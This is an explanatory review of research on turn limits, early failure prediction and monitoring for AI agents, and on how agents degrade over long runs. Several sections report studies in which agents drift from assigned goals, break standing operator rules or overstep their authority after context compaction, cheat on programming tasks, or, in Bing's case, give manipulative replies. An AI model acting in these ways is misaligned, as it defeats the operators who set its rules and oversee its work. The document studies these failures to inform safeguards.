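An agent that knows its turn limit can plan its work to fit, so it can score very differently from one that works as usual until the software stops it. At 44 turns, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 60% with the countdown and 24% when Gao and Peng calculated its score from unlimited runs. Success curves that evaluators calculate from finished runs show performance under a limit the agent doesn't know about, so at low limits they can greatly understate what it would achieve if it knew the limit.

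Announced limits also make the bounds based on censored runs less reliable. With the countdown at the 75th percentile, GPT 4.1 solved 57 tasks and produced no patch on 3. Treating those 3 as censored would put its score without a limit between 57% and 60%, but it solved 62% without one. That gap may be chance, but the bounds don't account for runs in which the agent rushes and submits a poor answer, because those runs don't count as stopped.

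Whether an agent is told its limit matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a small announced limit could lead the agent to give up on a task it can do. A high limit that the agent isn't told about avoids this, provided the software saves partial work. If operators will run the agent with a visible limit, testing it with an announced limit gives the more relevant score.

Some evaluations fall between the two. In *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks agents to rebuild programs from scratch, the software warns an agent to wrap up only when fewer than 20 steps or 10 minutes remain. The agent can still make sure its work compiles, but it is too late to change its approach to the task. If an evaluator reports only "a limit of 100 turns", readers can't tell which of these arrangements produced the score.

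## Can an agent or a monitor tell early that a run will fail?

A fixed limit would matter much less if an operator could recognise failing runs early. The warning could come from the agent, when asked whether it still expects to finish, or from a separate monitor that follows the run. Researchers have tried both and report substantial savings. But most of their results combine runs from many different tasks, so a predictor can score well by recognising hard tasks, even if it can't tell when a run is going badly.

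### The agent's own forecast

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether models can forecast how much more budget a run will need. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, first did tasks with no budget limit. The researchers then replayed each run to the model that produced it, stopping after each turn to show it the usage so far and a budget for the whole task. The model had to give a range for how much more it would need, or answer "impossible" if it could no longer succeed within the budget. The tasks were the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that require several searches, SWE-bench coding tasks, and Warehouse, a simulated business with budgets for money, time and storage space.

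The forecasts were too optimistic. In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Models that completed more tasks tended to be better at predicting which runs would succeed, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.35.

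Even late warnings can save tokens. Stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but it would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If half of all runs succeed, a loss of 4.2 points means stopping about one successful run in twelve. The savings were 42% to 91% on Warehouse, 7% to 51% on SWE-bench, and 0% to 19% on the search questions, where most models finished within a few turns.

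These savings don't account for the cost of asking for the forecasts. Lin and colleagues also did not ask agents for forecasts during live runs, so it is unknown whether asking would change how an agent works.

Training can improve a model's forecast of whether a run can still succeed. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was right about this in Sokoban 25.5% of the time before training and about 90% afterwards. Its estimated ranges for the remaining budget were still poor, and after further training fewer than half contained the true value. In tests with other small models and tasks, estimators trained on one type of task kept only 17% to 36% of their score when tested on another.

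### Error rates per check and per run

Lin and colleagues report false-abort rates per check of 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 6.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant. GPT-5.2 Instant wrongly answered "impossible" in 183 of 2,776 checks. A live system would check after every turn, and one wrong "impossible" answer is enough to stop a run. If errors were independent, the chance of stopping a successful run would grow quickly with the number of checks.

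| Error rate per check | Successful runs stopped after 10 checks | After 50 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 20% | 67% |
| 6.6% | 49% | 97% |

A model that wrongly predicts at one turn that a run will fail will often make the same mistake at the next. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two checks that each let 98% of successful runs continue. Together they let 98% continue if both stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. An operator therefore has to count how many successful runs the checks stop, because the error rate per check isn't enough to calculate the total.

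The published false-abort rates are probably also too low, because the totals appear to include checks on failed runs, where a false abort is impossible. Qwen3 235B solved about nine of its 128 Sokoban puzzles, too few to account for the 1,038 checks in its total. Half of the Warehouse runs counted as failures, so excluding them would roughly double the rates there, raising GPT-5.2's from 13.8% to about 28%.

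Warehouse also produced 545 of the 562 false aborts. It has no natural pass or fail, so the researchers added a cash target and resource budgets to each finished run, making half of the targets reachable. On SWE-bench, none of the five models wrongly answered "impossible" in 512 checks each. This is encouraging for coding agents, but those checks were a sample of the turns in 64 runs per model, and asking at every turn would give a model more chances to be wrong.

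### A separate monitor for coding runs

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built FailFast, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters that monitors a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. It estimates the risk of failure from the original issue and the agent's last eight steps. It needs only the text of the run, so it also works with models whose internals are not public.

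The researchers trained FailFast on whether each run eventually succeeded and on two other signals. The first was test progress, which they measured by replaying each run's commands and checking how many of the tests for the fix passed with the agent's unfinished edits. In use, FailFast has no access to those tests, so it estimates progress from the text. The second signal came from pairs of runs on the same issue, one successful and one failed, at a similar stage. Runs can last up to 100 steps. FailFast raises no alarm in the first 20, and after that it stops a run only when enough steps have looked risky.

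Wang and colleagues set FailFast's threshold by the share of successful runs it would stop. With a target of 5%, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of all tokens across four models. It saved the most on Qwen3.6-27B, the model whose runs it was trained on. FailFast stopped 67 of 500 test runs, of which 51 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. It missed the other 116 failed runs.

The researchers compared FailFast with a rule that used only the number of steps. That rule also stopped 16 successful runs, caught 33 failing ones and saved 11.4% of tokens, more than half of FailFast's 20.4%. With the weaker Qwen3.5-9B, both methods caught 34.7% of failing runs, but FailFast caught them earlier and saved 15.7% of tokens, compared with 10.9% for the step rule.

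The second part of the system, RestartSmart, starts a new run after an alarm. The new run doesn't see the old conversation, but it can inspect, apply or discard the earlier edits. RestartSmart raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8% and used 43.8% more tokens than a single attempt at each task. This test used a looser alarm threshold, which stopped about a quarter of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Restarting from scratch after the same alarms gave a success rate of 66.8% and used 18.2% more tokens than a single attempt. Most of the benefit came from keeping the edits, partly because they helped the agent recover from false alarms.

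### Predicted results in evaluations

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses early prediction to make benchmarks cheaper. It stops a run when it can predict the result with high confidence, and records the predicted result, which can be a success. In one example, an agent made the correct one-line fix at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps testing it.

EarlyEval uses two sets of decision trees, one to predict success and one to predict failure. At each step, their inputs are several hundred measurements, such as how often the agent has edited files, which errors it has encountered and what its recent text contains. If the benchmark includes a reference solution, the inputs also include how much the agent's work overlaps with it. The run stops when either prediction passes a confidence threshold.

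On SWE-bench Verified with a threshold of 0.95, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs and was right about 95% of them. It saved 26% of steps and changed agents' scores by an average of 1.1 percentage points. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 saved 63% of steps but changed scores by 4.1 points. Across three benchmarks, Shi and colleagues' recommended settings saved 13% to 26% of steps with 89% to 97% accuracy.

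A wrong prediction does less damage in benchmark testing than in real use, because nobody loses finished work and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the score. But the success predictor was unreliable on two benchmarks, so Shi and colleagues ranked agents there using only the failure predictor, whose errors can only lower a score. This lowered the TerminalBench score of OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.5 by 4.6 points. The researchers recommend EarlyEval for repeated testing during development and full runs for published scores.

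The researchers tested EarlyEval on agents that were not in its training data, but that data included other agents' runs of the same tasks. EarlyEval could therefore learn which tasks most agents fail. This is acceptable for estimating a benchmark score, although it could lead EarlyEval to underestimate a new agent that solves tasks earlier agents could not. The test is poor evidence that EarlyEval can recognise a failing run on a new task.

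### Hidden-state probes

A monitor can also read a model's hidden state, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Ruan and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict failure from these numbers. They used three small models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on a crafting game and a simulated shopping site.

Such predictors are usually judged by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. At best, the probe reached 0.86 after one round of the crafting game. With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, stopping rules saved up to 60.2% of generated tokens in the game and 54.9% in the shop. With a target of 95%, they saved up to 45.0% and 41.5%.

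These targets apply to a whole run, across the checks in each of its first six rounds. Ruan and colleagues calculate that an operator needs at least about 299 successful test runs to show with 95% confidence that a rule keeps at least 99% of successful runs, even if the rule stops none of those test runs. For a target of 98%, the minimum is about 149.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

Published AUROCs for failure predictors are often between 0.85 and 0.94. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can reach such scores without any data from the run.

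Their example uses two tasks from Django, an open-source web framework. The same agent attempted each task ten times. It solved the first task nine times and the second task once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9. The 20 runs include ten failures and ten successes, so there are 100 ways to pair a failed run with a successful one.

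| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | Correct |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Tie |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | Wrong |

A tie counts as half, so the overall AUROC is (81 + 9) ÷ 100 = 0.90. Within each task it is 0.5, because all ten runs have the same score. The predictor would help someone decide which task to attempt, but not which of a task's ten runs to stop.

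The second measure is called within-task AUROC and compares only runs of the same task by the same model. In a large benchmark, it has almost no influence on the overall figure:

overall AUROC = w × (within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) × (AUROC between all other runs)

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and model. It was at most 0.00068 in the large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, so more than 99.93% of pairs compared runs from different tasks or models. If a monitor improved from chance to perfect ranking within the same task and model, and nothing else changed, its overall AUROC would rise by at most about 0.0003.

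### Early signals within a task

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then measured how well predictors work within tasks. Their data included 80,036 SWE-agent runs by three Llama 3 models, 67,074 OpenHands runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, and 6,834 runs by 17 models in ten areas of work. They took hidden states from 10,000 SWE-bench runs by two open-weight models. They trained their own predictors, rebuilt a published monitor called Automata, and retested EarlyEval on tasks outside its training data.

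| Predictor | Information available | Overall AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task's past failure rate | None from the run | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Their own, on SWE-agent runs | First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Their own, on OpenHands runs | First 2 to 20 turns | 0.660 to 0.672 | 0.494 to 0.501 |
| Automata | First turn | 0.565 | 0.507 |
| EarlyEval | None from the run | Up to 0.72 | 0.500 |
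| EarlyEval | Whole run | Up to 0.77 | Below 0.58 |

Early in a run, within-task AUROC scores were mostly between 0.50 and 0.55. Hidden-state probes did no better, averaging 0.509 and 0.513 for the two models. The hidden states contained a lot of information about which code repository the agent was working in, which would help a probe recognise hard tasks. For one model, the test had enough data to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but it could have missed a weaker signal.

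Run length was also almost no help within tasks. A predictor based on the number of turns and tokens so far scored 0.502 to 0.503 there, although it beat the best hidden-state probe on overall AUROC. Mehtiyev and Assunção's data did not allow this comparison. However, the predictor was tested after one, three, five and ten turns. All runs had the same number of turns at each check, so it could compare them only by the tokens they had accumulated. The result therefore does not show that a limit of 80 or 100 turns would stop good and bad runs equally often.

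Failures were harder to predict for stronger models. Across the 17 models, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, with a correlation of -0.66. It was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These per-model figures are rough because the whole collection had only 1,000 pairs of a successful and a failed run on the same task, or about 59 per model. But the SWE-agent runs, which provide much more data, show the same pattern. After ten turns, AUROC was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest.

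### Stopping runs or choosing tasks

If predictors mainly recognise hard tasks, an operator might do better to choose tasks carefully than to stop runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. At each step, a policy picked a task and drew one of its recorded runs at random. The run's tokens were subtracted from the budget, and the policy received the run's outcome. Solved tasks were removed from the pool, and the aim was to solve as many as possible.

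With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B solved 53 tasks when it took them in rotation, and 162 under a policy that favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token. A policy given the true success rates solved 173. The estimates started from another model's results and were updated after each attempt.

Stopping runs early did not help. On 250 tasks attempted by another model, Laguna-XS.2, the researchers used Automata to stop risky runs after five turns. Depending on the budget, early stopping solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than choosing tasks well, and no more than simple rotation. Combining early stopping with task choice lowered the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, which could be chance.

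Turn caps did no better. On the OpenHands runs, rotation with a cap solved 15.7 tasks, compared with 37.9 for task choice without one. Those two methods differ in both the cap and how tasks were chosen, but adding a cap to task choice also lowered the number solved. The agents in the recordings did not know about any cap, however, and Gao and Peng's results suggest that a countdown would have reduced the losses.

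The researchers also simulated monitors of different quality to see how good one would have to be. On the Laguna runs, stopping at turn five improved on task choice only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. On the OpenHands runs, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million. This is probably because a small budget is spent on tasks where runs nearly always succeed, which leaves few failures to stop.

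These break-even figures apply to an operator who can skip hard tasks. An evaluator has to run the whole benchmark, and a company that handles customers' requests can't accept only the easy ones. For them, a monitor's value depends on how many tokens it saves for each success it loses, and a much weaker monitor might be worthwhile if lost successes are easy to replace. The task-choice policies also used each task's average token count from the recorded runs, which an operator facing new tasks would not have. Starting with another model's success rates can also make a policy worse. On the OpenHands runs, the policy solved 46.1 tasks when it started with another model's results and 52.5 when it started with no information.

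### Later signals and FailFast

Failure is hardest to predict in the first few turns. Across the same 63,657 SWE-agent runs, all lasting at least ten turns, within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Among runs still going at turn 20, it was 0.653. FailFast waits 20 steps before it can raise an alarm, and it was trained on test progress and on pairs of runs from the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that these differences help explain its better results, but they did not retest FailFast.

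One published test of FailFast removed the agent's recent steps from its input, leaving the issue text and apparently the step count. At the 5% setting, the share of failing runs FailFast caught fell from 30.5% to 22.8% for Qwen3.6-27B, but only from 39.8% to 39.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. Much of its skill at that setting therefore seems to come from recognising difficult issues. At looser settings, the recent steps mattered more for both models.

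Comparing restarted runs with continued ones is another way to test whether an alarm identifies bad runs or hard tasks. A fresh attempt should succeed much more often than the continued run if the alarm identifies a bad run on a task the agent can usually do, and about equally often if it identifies a hard task. The table shows both success rates for stopped runs, calculated from the numbers Wang and colleagues report. The false-stop setting is the target share of successful runs that the alarm stops.

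| Model | Success rate over all runs | False-stop setting | Stopped runs, if continued | Stopped runs, restarted from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 10% | 14% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 25% | 25% | 28% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62% | 10% | 28% | 37% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62% | 25% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67% | 10% | 30% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67% | 25% | 41% | 42% |

Fresh attempts succeeded far less often than the model's average, so FailFast raised its alarms mostly on hard tasks. Fresh attempts still succeeded slightly more often than continued runs, by 1 to 8 percentage points, which suggests that FailFast also detects some runs that have gone wrong. The gap was larger at the stricter setting and smallest for the model with the highest success rate. Part of the gap may exist only because a fresh attempt gets a full 100 steps. Shen and colleagues found a larger gap, but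 their method of choosing restart points takes too much computation for live use.

The challenge is itself limited because it relies on recorded runs, most of them coding runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also examined 10,832 runs from tau2-bench, which tests customer-service and other tool-using agents. Knowing only how often each task fails would be enough for a high overall AUROC there too, but they did not test whether early steps in those runs reveal that a run will fail. Within-task AUROC can be calculated only for tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, which were between 22% and 41% of the tasks in their main collections.

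Recognising partway through a run that a task is hard can still be useful, because a new task has no record of past attempts and the run may be the first sign of its difficulty. Stopping then saves the remaining tokens, but the same agent will probably fail again, so a stronger model or a person is a better next step. Restarting the same agent makes more sense when it usually solves that kind of task and this run has gone wrong.

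## Does an agent behave worse as a run grows longer?

The safety argument for a message limit is that a model becomes less accurate, or follows its instructions less closely, as a conversation gets longer. Microsoft set the best-known limit of this kind in February 2023, shortly after adding a chatbot to its search engine, Bing.

### The Bing chat limits

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, published after a week of tests with invited users, reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give unhelpful replies in a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft suggested this happened because long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of examples, includes replies in which Bing professed love to a New York Times reporter and insisted that the reporter's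 marriage was loveless.

Microsoft then capped chats at 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day, where an exchange is one question and one reply. After the fifth, the user had to start a new conversation. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 exchanges, and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. These figures suggest that the cap would interrupt few people, although 50 messages is about 25 exchanges, so the 1% leaves out chats of 6 to 24 exchanges, which the cap would also have interrupted. The figures don't show that replies got worse after the fifth exchange, and the trouble Microsoft had described began at 15. In a later post, Microsoft described the cap as a response to "a handful of cases" that internal testing would not typically find.

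Within days, Microsoft raised the cap to 6 per session and 60 per day (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*), then to 8 per session (gHacks, *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*). On 8 March it raised the cap to 10 and 120. A Microsoft executive said that progress on quality had given the company the confidence to expand testing (Digital Trends, 2023). Microsoft later raised the cap to 15 and 150 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*), then to 20 and 200 (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit*).

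The last of these caps was four times the first, and above the 15 questions at which Microsoft had first seen trouble. The original cap of 5 therefore looks like a precaution the company could apply at once, not a measured point at which chats go wrong. None of the posts gives the share of bad replies at different chat lengths.

### Rising and accumulating risk

A longer run gives more chances for something to go wrong even if the model never gets worse. If the risk of an incident is p in every turn, the chance of at least one incident in n turns is

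1 − (1 − p)^n

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of behaving badly on each turn, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 turns is about 9.5%. Splitting the work into five runs of 20 turns leaves that total risk unchanged.

Suppose instead that the risk per turn is 0.1% for the first 20 turns and 1% after that. One run of 100 turns then has a 56% chance of an incident, while five runs of 20 turns still have a combined chance of 9.5%. A limit of 20 turns would prevent most incidents in this case, if shorter runs can do the same work.

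Even if the risk of an incident is the same on every turn, a limit can help when the agent never recovers from one. At a risk of 0.1% per turn, a 100-turn run contains on average 4.9 turns at or after an incident. Five 20-turn runs contain about one such turn in total, because each new run starts without the earlier error.

Studies that compare short and long tasks often can't show whether an agent's risk of error rises during a run or stays constant. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents operate a simulated vending machine. Each subtask is very simple, but performance often deteriorates over long periods. A rising risk could cause this, but so could a small constant risk of an error that the agent never corrects.

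*ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on software tasks that needed chains of dependent repairs. The mean score fell from 83.4% at depth 1 to 23.1% at depth 8. If depth is the number of repairs that must all succeed, and each has an 83.4% chance, the expected score at depth 8 is 0.834^8, or 23.4%, so the agents need not have got worse as the chain grew. This estimate is rough because the models differ in ability. Averaging over unequal models would raise the expected score, which leaves room for some rise in the risk of failure at each repair.

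*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the number of dependent steps in a task from 2 to 32. Each doubling multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64. At that rate, an agent that completed 90% of the 2-step tasks would complete about 61% of the 32-step tasks. If every step carried the same risk of failure, it would complete only 19%, so these results give no evidence that later steps were riskier.

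*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long agent tasks, argues instead that errors do not simply compound at a constant rate. It cites work in which coding agents showed measurable warning signs before they failed, and other work in which failures clustered at one stage of the run. Both findings are evidence against a perfectly constant risk, but clustering at one stage does not show that risk rises steadily with length.

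### Accuracy as the context fills

Each turn adds to the text the model has to read, and the amount of text could itself cause errors. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Even when the models could find all the relevant information, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, though it stayed well within the models' claimed limits.

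The decline is mostly gradual. *ATLAS* (2026) measured 26 models at lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most models lost roughly the same number of points each time the length doubled. Beyond that, some declined slowly, losing 5 to 15 points by 1 million tokens, while others dropped abruptly. GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 points at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12 points over the same interval. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) also compared 26 models and found a median loss of 10.4 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Most invented more answers about things the documents did not mention.

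Some newer models decline much less. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded abstract puzzles with other, unsolved puzzles. As the length grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant.

Models can fail abruptly once a task passes a certain length, but that length varies widely. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had models count the items in a list. Claude Fable 5 counted correctly up to 317 items, apart from a few slips, then failed within a narrow range of lengths. Across all the measurements, the breaking point varied by a factor of about 100. It also depended on how the items were separated. One model could count to 89 with commas but only to 19 with section signs. Even if the breaking point were a fixed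 number of tokens, it would not correspond to a fixed number of messages, because some turns add much more text than others.

The content of the text may matter more than the amount. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested five small open-weight models on finding a fact in a long input. With 32,000 tokens of neutral text, one model lost no accuracy. When the same space held statements that resembled the right one, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The neutral-text result conflicts with the 2025 finding that length hurts performance even without distracting text, perhaps because looking up a fact is easier than reasoning with it. An agent's history, with its failed attempts and outdated versions of files, probably resembles the competing statements more than the neutral text.

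### Compaction as a remedy

The amount of text does not appear to be the main problem. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, success declined faster when the history was compressed. Each doubling of the steps multiplied the odds of success by 0.5 with a compressed history, compared with 0.64 with the full history. Padding the history with extra text did not significantly change the rate of decline. *ProgramDistill* also found that scores fell with depth among runs with similar amounts of context.

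*No Reset* (2026) found that agents can perform worse when the context window is either very large or very small. When agents worked through a series of coding tasks in one continuous session and could keep up to 900,000 tokens of history, pass rates fell by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro. On a different benchmark, made up of separate tasks, a 32,000-token window forced frequent summaries and lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points.

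The exact compaction threshold may not matter between those extremes. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on long research and programming tasks in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, triggering compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The threshold did not measurably affect the score for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. On these tasks the agent's work stays in files that it can read again, so a poor summary does less harm than it would in a conversation.

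Whether compaction helps also depends on the model. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether assistants could still use evidence from earlier in a conversation. GPT-5 and the other leading models were stable throughout. Two small Qwen models did much worse deep into the conversation and partly recovered after compaction, while a larger one kept declining.

### Instructions spread over several messages

People often reveal what they want a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects language models by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, a simulated user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. The user waits until later messages to say how many snowballs Jay makes per hour, how many melt and how many he needs.

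Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model received it all at once. Models given all the pieces in a single message kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording needed to split the instruction was not the main cause of the drop. The models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on it. Their best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled.

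This effect is abrupt, but it comes too early to justify a limit. When the researchers split each of 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were already much less reliable with two pieces, and further splitting made little difference. A cap of five exchanges would therefore prevent almost none of the loss in reliability.

Starting a new conversation helped more than repeating the instructions. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1% when the instructions arrived in pieces, one at a time. Repeating all the pieces in a final message raised the average to 76.6%, and giving them in one message at the start of a new conversation raised it to 90.9%. The last two conditions contain the same instructions, so the extra 14 points must come from removing the earlier exchange.

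In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models and tested what in the earlier exchange lowers scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for the small open-weight model Qwen3-14B, with Grok 4.5 at 0.164. When they replayed conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged.", scores rose by 0.069 in a subset of 264 conversations. Scores rose by 0.068 when they repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply, so the content of the replies caused the loss, not their length.

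Deleting old replies does not always help, however. Across the full set of 2,973 conversations, scores rose by only 0.027 on average, and they fell on programming tasks. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, deletion turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on whether replacing it helped, so a rule that drops the oldest messages would often drop the wrong ones.

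Results from real conversations are less consistent. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' questions and their follow-ups, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 at the first follow-up. GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2 and then levelled off, while a Llama model's fell at every follow-up. Follow-up questions may be harder, and only 40 of the 238 conversations reached the fifth. In *FronTalk* (2026), where a user requests changes to a website, cutting the context from 30,000 to 10,000 tokens raised one of Claude Sonnet 4's scores from 42.0 to 47.8. The score was 76.1 when all the requests were in one message.

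These results matter most for agents when a person keeps adding requirements. A coding agent that receives the whole task at the start may take 100 turns without facing this problem.

### Drift from the assigned goal

An agent can also stay competent but start to pursue something other than its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models as managers of a simulated stock portfolio. The agent's overall goal was to minimise carbon emissions, but it was told to first maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice that the profit phase was over and return to its overall goal. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase up to 64 steps (one step is one trading quarter) and measured the agent's investments over the next 10 steps.

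Drift generally grew with the length of the first phase, but the models differed so much that a limit suited to GPT-4o mini would have stopped Claude 3.5 Sonnet unnecessarily. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, and after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens it drifted only slightly, by failing to sell some old stocks.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and drift mostly fell to much lower levels. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's own actions with random sentences, and drift rose as these examples accumulated. They concluded that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, and that distance from the original instructions mattered less. They call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations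 were not statistically significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift*, a follow-up by Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), used the same simulation with newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Messages in the simulation pressed each agent to abandon its goal. All the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over after 30 steps in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, several continued its behaviour. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A step limit would have treated the sound and corrupted histories alike, since both were 30 steps long. If operators hand a failing run to a stronger model with its history intact, that model may continue the drift.

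If Arike and colleagues' explanation is right, a fresh start with the goal restated should stop the copying, but neither study tested this. In an emergency-room version of the simulation, most of the newer models recovered from an inherited history without a fresh start.

Drift can still rise quickly in newer models. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row and a rule to follow throughout. Comments in the code argued against the rule. In one setting, the rule was to save time by skipping a security check. GPT-5 mini followed it at first, but by the ninth request it broke the rule in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it.

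Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a risk that rises sharply with length. But the agent also met more arguments against the rule as it worked, so the number of requests and the pressure rose together. Without the comments, violations were much rarer, although they increased over time in one setting. The agent also drifted towards more security, which an operator might not mind. These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and models from late 2026 may behave differently.

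### Safeguards and standing rules

A long context can disturb a model's training to refuse harmful requests. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added padding to agents' tasks and found that refusal rates shifted unpredictably. Some models refused much more often after a certain amount of padding, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety. Ability also dropped sharply by the time the context reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models with context windows of more than a million tokens. Operators could not use these results to set one limit for all models, because the models did not all change in the same direction.

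The clearest measurements from 2026 concern rules from an operator or user, such as not emailing anyone outside the company. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models such a rule, followed it with ordinary work and then asked for something that would break it. No model broke the rule when it had the full history, but after one compaction the models broke it in 30% of cases. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a similar comparison. The table shows how often agents broke the rule or overstepped their authority.

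| What the model could read | Chen | *The Missing Boundary* |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 0% | 0% |
| A summary that kept the rule | 0% | 0% |
| A summary that left it out | 40% | 87% |

The first figure in the bottom row comes from only 63 cases, but the pattern is the same in both studies. Length alone did not cause the violations. In one of Chen's tests, GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, broke it 60% of the time when a summary omitted it, and obeyed it again when Chen put the rule back. That history is short for a real run, so the test cannot rule out that length causes violations at 500,000 tokens.

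Rules become less likely to survive as an agent's context is repeatedly compacted into summaries. Salle and colleagues gave agents three rules against cheating on a programming task. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of them, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The loss was gradual and varied by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73. Agents that cheated started before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain why they began.

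Salle and colleagues found that summaries in real coding sessions omitted 6% of the requirements for what to build, but about 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. The agent can often recover the build requirements from its files, but the other instructions may exist only in the conversation.

When Chen reinserted the rule after every compaction, which took only about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero. Putting the rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that compaction preserves, also prevented the increase. An operator who relied on a message limit instead would have to end every run before its first compaction, which comes at about turn 90 in the example run with a 200,000-token window.

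## When should a run pause for a person to review it?

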